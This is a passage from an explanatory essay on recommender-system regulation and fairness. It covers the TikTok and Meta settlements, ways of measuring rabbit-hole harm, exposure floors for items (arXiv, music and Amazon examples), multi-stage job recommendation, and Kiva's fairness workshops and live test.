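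Meta will pay the last $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok each adopt matching limits and pay a matching amount, with half of the money depending on each company. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) could find no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. There is a reasonable argument for common rules, since teenagers who reach a limit on Instagram can switch to TikTok. But the arrangement gives states a financial reason to prefer Meta's terms to better ones. Massachusetts, which has its own lawsuit pending against TikTok, is guaranteed about $366 million from Meta and could receive up to $516 million in all.

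A month after Meta's settlement, TikTok settled with Alabama on terms that look similar. It will pay the state $116.2 million, and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle. European officials told reporters that this agreement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case.

### Measuring harm

The Commission can find TikTok in breach if the company assessed a serious risk carelessly or adopted safeguards that don't work, without proving that the feed made a particular person ill. This standard makes sense for a law meant to prevent harm, particularly when the company holds most of the data. But without a measure of harm, neither side can tell whether a new safeguard is good enough.

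TikTok acknowledged in its 2025 risk report that repeated exposure to allowed videos can harm wellbeing, according to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026). TikTok rated the risk remaining after safeguards "Medium", partly based on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those removals don't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows. TikTok also gave a single rating to a broad category that covered everything from extended use to dangerous challenges, and it judged its user tools by how many people adopted them.

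Isola proposes a better test, which measures how often and for how long users get runs of recommendations that are harmful because of repetition. TikTok could report, for each age group, the share of users for whom one sensitive theme made up more than a fifth of a week's videos. This would still measure exposure rather than harm. People who already feel low may seek out sad videos, so a link between sad feeds and depression wouldn't show which came first.

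A randomized comparison would help, and TikTok has run something close to one. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that didn't receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. In August 2026 US senators demanded answers from TikTok about his death. The review doesn't establish that the missing safeguards would have saved him. But if TikTok kept the data, regulators could use the comparison to learn how much the changes reduced repeated exposure. A company could instead compare two safeguards, so that all minors in the test have some protection.

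The US settlement provides better access to data but has a narrower purpose. An independent auditor will review Meta's compliance every year for five years, with access to internal documents and raw data. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it. Experts told Kliger (2026) that checking compliance is different from checking whether the settlement reduces harm. Meta could enforce the two-hour limit perfectly while teenagers moved to another app and slept no better. The states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents and researchers may never see the results. Meta has also agreed to share consenting users' data with a new research foundation, and the public may learn more from that.

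### The freedom to watch

People have good reasons to watch many videos on a painful subject. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may want to hear from others who have recovered, and a limit on repetition could take away videos she values. This objection doesn't apply to the strongest part of the Commission's case, which is that TikTok should follow users' stated wishes. If a user presses "not interested" and the feed soon shows her the same subject again, protecting her freedom to choose is a reason to intervene.

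The problem is harder when users explicitly ask for content that harms them. A teenager with an eating disorder might sincerely ask for dieting videos. A feed built on stated preferences would show them to her, and only a limit on repetition would stop it. The Commission criticizes TikTok both for ignoring what users say and for failing to prevent repetition, but the two remedies conflict for this teenager. Overriding her choice is easier to justify because she is a minor. But the Commission also wants to protect vulnerable adults, whom TikTok could identify only by guessing at their mental health. A limit for everyone would protect their privacy but restrict many people who don't need it.

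Restrictions on teenagers have similar drawbacks. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026), finds several of Meta's new terms reasonable but says they force a trade-off when a teenager needs flexibility. She expects the age checks to make Meta collect more data about all its users. Massachusetts officials say nobody will have to submit government identification. Critics also argue that the states used the settlement to obtain terms that courts would have struck down as unconstitutional in a law. It isn't clear that users who object can challenge a private agreement.

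### Do limits on features reach the objective?

A time limit reduces how much a teenager watches but doesn't change how the videos are ranked. If a limit cut the girl's viewing on the sixth day from 100 videos to 50, she would still see about 31 on dieting, six times as many as on the first day. She might sleep more, which matters, but the same share of her feed would be about dieting. Almost everyone Kliger interviewed named the engagement-optimized algorithm as the main thing the settlement had left unchanged.

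The chronological feed does replace the objective, but only for users who choose it. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson that few users change their default settings, and that the requirement covers only the home feed. She said that users dislike chronological feeds, and that she would have preferred to let them pick the topics and people their recommendations draw on. Meta has to remind teenagers about the option but has little commercial reason to make it appealing. Article 38 of the DSA has much the same weakness.

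The Commission's demand that TikTok rely on explicit wishes would change the objective for everyone. It might also make the feed worse for people who rarely say what they want, since much of TikTok's appeal is that it learns their tastes without asking. A compromise can easily have little effect. In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement when they recommend content to children, but a platform could comply by adding survey answers with a weight of 1%.

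A limit on how much of a feed one sensitive theme can fill would be easier to check. The platform could still aim for engagement, but not by repeating the same theme. The effect on total viewing could also be small. If TikTok capped dieting videos at 20% of the girl's feed, she would finish 48 videos on the sixth day instead of 65. If only 2 in every 100 users were like her, and the rest finished 40 videos each, the total across all users would fall by less than 1%. If TikTok argues that rabbit holes are rare, it can't easily claim that preventing them would ruin its business.

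## Recommendations that must be fair to both users and suppliers

If TikTok limits how many dieting videos it shows, some viewers will be better off, but the people who make those videos will lose part of their audience. Conversely, when a platform gives neglected suppliers more exposure, some users get recommendations they like less.

Two systems show how large this loss can be and who bears it. One is an experimental recommender for arXiv, a free online archive of research papers, which Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg built for *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (2024). The other is Kiva, a nonprofit website where people make small loans to borrowers around the world. Kiva's ranking affects which borrowers lenders see.

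### A floor for every item

In Greenwood and colleagues' model, the system shows each user one item. Let w be the chance that user i clicks on item j, and let ρ be the probability that the system shows it to her. The model gives every user and every item a score:

**User's score = sum over items of (ρ × w) ÷ her highest w**

**Item's score = sum over users of (ρ × w) ÷ sum over users of w**

A user's score compares the clicks she is expected to make with those she would make if she always saw her favorite item. An item's score compares its expected clicks with those it would get if every user saw it, so it measures exposure to people who might be interested. The system then solves this problem:

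**Maximize the lowest user score, with every item's score at least γ × I\***

Here I\* is the highest score that all items can reach at once, and γ sets how strict the floor is, from 0 (no floor) to 1. The price of fairness is the percentage by which the lowest user score falls when γ rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose a system recommends one of two papers to each of two readers, Ana and Ben. Ana has a 90% chance of clicking on paper 1 and a 10% chance of clicking on paper 2, while Ben's tastes are the opposite. If the system shows each reader their favorite, both readers score 100%, the best result available to them. Each paper gets 0.9 expected clicks out of a possible 1.0, and no other policy would give both papers a higher score. Even the strictest achievable minimum score for papers therefore doesn't lower either reader's score.

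Now suppose Ben has the same tastes as Ana. Without a floor, the system never shows paper 2. The strictest floor requires it to show each paper half the time. Each reader's expected clicks fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and their score falls to 56%, so the price of fairness is 44%. With γ at 0.5, the system needs to show paper 2 only a quarter of the time, and both readers score 78%.

The outcome depends heavily on how an item's score is defined. If the floor required equal clicks, paper 2 would need 90% of the showings to make up for its lack of appeal, and the readers' scores would fall to 20%.

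### Why varied tastes make fairness cheaper

Greenwood and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for two types of users who rank any number of items in opposite orders. The price of fairness is lowest when the types are equally common, and it rises as one type comes to dominate. With ten readers and the same two papers, the strictest floor has these effects:

| Readers who prefer paper 1 | Readers who prefer paper 2 | Lowest reader score |
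|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 8 | 2 | 81% |
| 10 | 0 | 56% |

In the second row, the two readers who like paper 2 provide most of the clicks it needs, so the other eight see it only about a fifth of the time. Greenwood and colleagues therefore advise platforms to apply a floor across all users instead of within each like-minded group. If the floor applied only to the eight, their scores would fall to 56%.

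### Users the system doesn't know

An item that few people want still needs an audience to reach its guaranteed minimum, and the system may find that audience among newcomers. Suppose half of a music service's listeners love jazz and half love metal. Each group always clicks on its favorite, clicks on folk 20% of the time, and almost never clicks on the other group's favorite. The service knows the tastes of 80% of its listeners. It treats the other 20%, the newcomers, as average listeners who have a 50% chance of clicking on jazz, a 50% chance of clicking on metal, and a 20% chance of clicking on folk.

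| Lowest listener score | Service knows everyone's tastes | Service treats newcomers as average |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | 100% | 50% |
| Strictest floor | 60% | 20% |

With no floor, newcomers get jazz or metal at random and are pleased half the time, but with the strictest floor they get only folk. Known fans are the most reliable source of clicks for jazz and metal, so the system fills folk's quota with newcomers first and keeps more of the known fans in those two genres. The known fans score 70%, more than the 60% they would get if the service knew everyone's tastes.

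Maximizing the lowest user score does not protect the newcomers, because the system uses the same bad estimates. It calculates that folk gives a newcomer 40% of her best possible result (20% ÷ 50%), but the true figure is 20%. Greenwood and colleagues proved that without a floor, ignorance of a user's tastes need not lower the worst-off user's score by more than half. With the strictest floor, the loss can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

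People with flexible tastes can end up in a similar position. Some algorithms send less popular items to users with weak preferences, and Greenwood and colleagues cite an argument that this rewards users for acting fussier than they are. The burden may also fall repeatedly on the same people. *Exploring Social Choice Mechanisms for Recommendation Fairness in SCRUF* (2023) used Kiva data to study fairness toward two groups of loans, one defined by size and the other by the 16 countries with the lowest funding rates. Lenders who were a good match for one group were mostly a good match for the other, so a system seeking flexible lenders would tend to choose the same ones for both.

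### What happened with real papers

To test their theory, Greenwood and colleagues compared the text of 14,307 computer science papers posted to arXiv in 2020 with earlier papers by 20,512 authors. They used text similarity to estimate how much a paper would interest an author, and it modestly but usefully predicted which papers the author later cited. When the system simply recommended each reader's best match, on average more than 47% of papers had less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any reader, even when there were as many readers as papers.

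The researchers then solved the optimization problem for random samples of 200 papers and 500 authors. On average, floors up to about 90% of the strictest level harmed the worst-off reader relatively little, but the harm rose steeply beyond that. The harm was greater when all the authors in a sample worked on similar subjects, as the theory predicts.

The theorem's warning about newcomers did not come true in these samples. When the researchers hid the data on 10% of the authors, those authors got such poor recommendations that adding a floor for items barely made them worse. A platform would therefore help new users more by learning their tastes than by removing the floor. But the test measures only how similar the recommendations are to what authors had already written, so it can't show whether a reader would welcome something different.

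### Longer lists cost more

Fairness to items reduces users' utility more when a platform recommends several items at once, as most do. *Equity by Design?* (Seputis, Timans and Verma, 2026) tested lists of one, five and ten items on film ratings, Amazon reviews and a synthetic data set. Strict exposure floors barely reduced users' average utility with one item per user, but the strictest floor reduced it by 15% to 25% with ten.

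People with different favorites may still share a second choice. Suppose 100 listeners split evenly among four favorite songs, A to D. Fans of B, C and D all rank A second, and fans of A rank B second. If the service recommends only each listener's favorite, every song reaches 25 people. If it recommends each listener's top two, A reaches 100 people, B reaches 50, and C and D reach 25 each. To give every song 50 listeners, the service must replace A on 50 lists with a song the listener likes less. If a favorite is worth 1, a second choice 0.8 and any other song 0.2, the average value of a list falls by 17%, from 1.8 to 1.5.

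A system can also perform well on average but serve some groups badly. When Seputis and colleagues maximized either average utility or the lowest individual utility, disadvantaged groups of users got recommendations 20% to 40% less relevant than those of advantaged groups. Minimizing losses in the worst-served groups instead narrowed this gap with little loss elsewhere.

### Adding the platform's revenue

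Now suppose the platform has an interest of its own, which is to maximize revenue. It earns $10 when it sells product 1 and $1 when it sells product 2, and its shoppers, Ana and Ben, have opposite tastes. Ben is much more likely to buy product 2, but showing him product 1 earns an average of $1, compared with 90 cents for product 2. The platform therefore shows product 1 to both shoppers. It gains an average of 10 cents, Ben's score drops to 11%, and product 2 has no sales.

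Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpolating Item and User Fairness in Multi-Sided Recommendations*, make revenue the objective and turn both kinds of fairness into constraints:

**Maximize revenue, with each item getting at least δ(items) of its fair outcome and each type of user getting at least δ(users) of its best outcome**

The platform chooses what counts as a fair outcome for items, such as the division that gives the worst-off item the most revenue. It also chooses the two fractions.

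Chen and colleagues tested this on Amazon review data with 30 fashion products and five types of shopper, each of whom saw up to three products. The platform lost about 38% of its maximum revenue under two earlier methods that balanced users and items but did not account for revenue. With both fractions set to 0.2, the new method kept the loss within 10%.

A floor of 0.2 is low, so these figures do not show that the new method provides the same fairness for less money. In the example with Ben, a user floor of 0.2 would require the platform to show him product 2 only one time in ten. The experiment also used randomly drawn revenue for each product, and shoppers' interests in this data happened to agree well with the platform's. The main advantage of the new method is that a company can see what each level of protection costs and choose one openly.

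A platform also has to learn what people want while it applies these floors. If it rarely shows a product, it learns little about who would buy that product. Chen and colleagues' algorithm therefore shows some products at random and loosens the floors at first, then does less of both as its estimates improve. The guaranteed limit on its average shortfall in revenue and fairness is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of visits, so halving the limit takes about eight times as many visits.

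Item fairness can increase sales. When Seputis and colleagues simulated purchases of goods in limited supply, stricter floors often raised the share of stock sold, because fewer shoppers saw products that had already run out. This could matter to a secondhand clothing site, but not to a music service whose songs never sell out. Moderate floors also raised the total value of simulated sales, but the researchers warn that this is weak evidence about real revenue because they had assigned higher values to less popular products.

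### Fair parts, unfair whole

Large recommender systems combine several models, and a company can make each one fair without making the system fair. Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, several of whom worked at LinkedIn, explain this problem in *From Models to Systems* (2024) using job recommendations. A first model cuts millions of jobs down to hundreds or thousands. Other models predict whether a user will view, click on or apply for each remaining job, and the system ranks the jobs by a weighted sum of these predictions, much as social media feeds rank posts. The goal is for users to get hired, but hires are slow and rare, so the system uses clicks and applications as proxies.

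In this invented example, the predictions for clicks and applications are perfectly accurate for both groups:

| | Job X | Job Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click, both groups | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of an application, both groups | 2% | 4% |
| Chance of being hired, Group A | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of being hired, Group B | 0.5% | 1.5% |

If the ranking weights an application less than five times as much as a click, everyone sees job X first, and Group A's members are three times as likely to be hired. If it weights an application more than that, everyone sees job Y first, and Group B has the advantage. An audit of the click and application models would find no disparity at either setting. If 80% of users belong to Group A, an engineer who tunes the weight to produce the most hires will choose one that puts job X first.

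Separate weights for each group would solve this, but they raise the legal problem of disparate treatment. Hsu and colleagues instead search for a single set of weights that balances average benefit with equality between groups. They tested this on three public data sets and a synthetic one, simulating differences in what groups wanted. Their method produced more equal results than random search or a search for the highest average benefit, though on one data set the average benefit was slightly lower than with random search.

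No choice of weights can help if the first model has already removed suitable jobs. Engineers often build that model for speed and judge it by a single outcome such as clicks. If it drops job Y, Group B's members will never see that job, however fair the later stages are. Hsu and colleagues look only at fairness to the people who receive recommendations, so how much exposure employers get would need a separate analysis.

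### Which borrowers need protection?

The mathematics can be applied only after someone has decided whom to protect and how to measure their welfare. Burke, Voida and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Fairness, Institutional Logics, and Social Choice* that optimizing a predefined metric is a poor match for real applications, where several groups make competing claims.

Kiva is a good place to examine those claims because fairness is part of its mission. By early 2026, it had lent $2.4 billion to 6 million borrowers, according to *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026). Visitors choose loans from search results, emails and themed rows on the website, many of them personalized. Outside the United States, local lending partners have often paid the borrower before the loan appears online, so Kiva's ranking mainly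 affects whether those partners can afford to lend to the next borrower.

For *The Many Faces of Fairness* (2023), Smith, Buhayh and colleagues interviewed 23 employees and found several ideas of fairness:

- **Good results:** Kiva should promote loans that improve borrowers' lives the most, or loans that lenders are most likely to get back.
- **Equal opportunity:** People with the least access to credit should get more help.
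- **Worthiness:** Lenders should be able to judge who deserves their money.
- **Duty:** Kiva should follow the right rules, though employees disagreed about what those were.

Employees who care about equal opportunity still have to decide whether to measure it across the world or within Kiva's own marketplace. Women have less access to credit in much of the world, but on Kiva their loans are more likely to get funded than men's. Small businesses in the United States struggle to attract lenders on the site, but some lenders believe that $25 does more good in a poorer country. Depending on where Kiva measures opportunity, a floor for "disadvantaged borrowers" could favor women or men, and Americans or people abroad.

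Some of the loans that help most go to people who may be unable to repay, so maximizing impact can conflict with limiting risk. One employee called this conflict a fallacy, since a lender can lend repaid money again. The argument depends on how often lenders relend. If borrowers repay 98% of the time and lenders always relend, $25 funds an average of 50 loans before it is lost. At a 90% repayment rate it funds 10, so each riskier loan would have to do five times as much good to match the total benefit. If lenders relend only 80% of repaid money, $25 funds about 4.6 loans at the higher repayment rate and 3.6 at the lower, and each riskier loan needs to do only about 30% more good.

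Equal opportunity also conflicts with lenders' preferences. Some lenders won't support a beauty salon because it doesn't seem important to them, and loans in Eastern Europe and parts of Asia get funded more slowly than those in Africa. Kiva could promote these loans more heavily, but lenders who feel pushed may leave, which would reduce the money available to all borrowers.

### "Playing God" or leaving it to the market

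Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues held workshops with nine Kiva employees between December 2024 and June 2025. Participants worried about "playing God" if Kiva decided which borrowers deserved attention. But leaving the choice to lenders isn't neutral, because Kiva still designs the page where they choose. As one of Smith and colleagues' interviewees put it, "We're responsible for who gets funded and who doesn't."

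One workshop participant suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. Another wanted lenders to be able to choose between browsing for themselves and letting Kiva pick. Participants disagreed about personalization. It might trap lenders in an "echo chamber" of familiar countries and causes, but it might keep them lending, which helps borrowers as a whole.

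Some of the unfairness begins before any algorithm ranks a loan. Employees said that a clear photograph of a smiling face attracts lenders, though some borrowers may come from cultures where people smile less in pictures. Guaranteeing these borrowers a minimum level of exposure would get their profiles more views, but it wouldn't make lenders respond to them as they do to smiling borrowers.

Each workshop agreed on three indicators that Kiva could track. The most popular were how many lenders become repeat users and how often loans get funded when they are nearly complete or about to expire. Participants could not agree on how to combine the indicators into an overall judgment. The number of repeat lenders should also be interpreted with care, because Kiva might keep more lenders by concentrating on borrowers who are already popular.

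These studies report what employees think is fair to borrowers and lenders, because neither group took part in the workshops or appears in the interview results. The researchers cite privacy, language and logistics as obstacles to including them. A borrower might care more about the interest her local partner charges than about how Kiva ranks her.

### What simulations cannot show

A live test at Kiva gave a more encouraging result than most simulations. *A Performance-preserving Fairness Intervention for Adaptive Microfinance Recommendation* (Burke, Ragothaman and colleagues, 2022) describes how Kiva tried to help stalled loans. Most loans on the site filled within four days, but the rest attracted little more money until shortly before their 30-day deadline. Kiva trained models to predict which loans were least likely to be fully funded that day and put 20 of them in a new row called "Spotlighted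 by Kiva".

For 20 days in 2021, some visitors saw this row in second place, while others saw a popular row of loans to groups there. Logged-in visitors added loans from the new row to their baskets at a 38% higher rate than loans from the row it replaced. For anonymous visitors, who rarely lend, the rate was 126% higher. None of the other rows showed a statistically significant change, and Kiva made the new row permanent.

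Simulations can miss such gains because they rely on records of what people chose from the items they saw. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 people who saw a popular loan funded it, and five of the 500 people who saw a neglected loan funded that one. Each loan attracted 1% of its viewers, but a test that rewards a system for predicting past choices would score recommending the neglected loan lower. Many simulations also assume that people pay equal attention to every position in a list, and they can't show whether a user who gets worse recommendations will stop coming back.

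Suppliers may change their behavior too. In *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings*, Smit and Santos (2026) model a platform where service providers choose how hard to work and some customers give bad ratings to hardworking members of a marginalized group. Promoting highly rated providers encourages good service but sends less work to that group. If the platform must ignore group membership, it has to trade off users' experience against fairness. If it can reserve some places in the search results for well-rated members of the group, the trade-off largely disappears, even when the platform is moderately uncertain how biased the ratings are. This is also a theoretical result, and reserving places could be illegal where the law requires decisions to ignore group membership.

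Kiva's live test also has gaps. Its visitors came to help people, so shoppers on a commercial site might respond differently to a row of neglected products. Burke, Ragothaman and colleagues counted loans added to baskets, which is a proxy for money lent, and did not report whether stalled loans were funded sooner. They also did not show whether the new row increased total lending or moved money away from other borrowers. Comparing visitors who saw the row with those who didn't would not fully settle this, because both groups lend to the same borrowers, and once one group funds a loan, the other can't. Kiva could get a clearer answer by switching the row on and off for everyone in randomly chosen weeks and comparing total lending and funding times.
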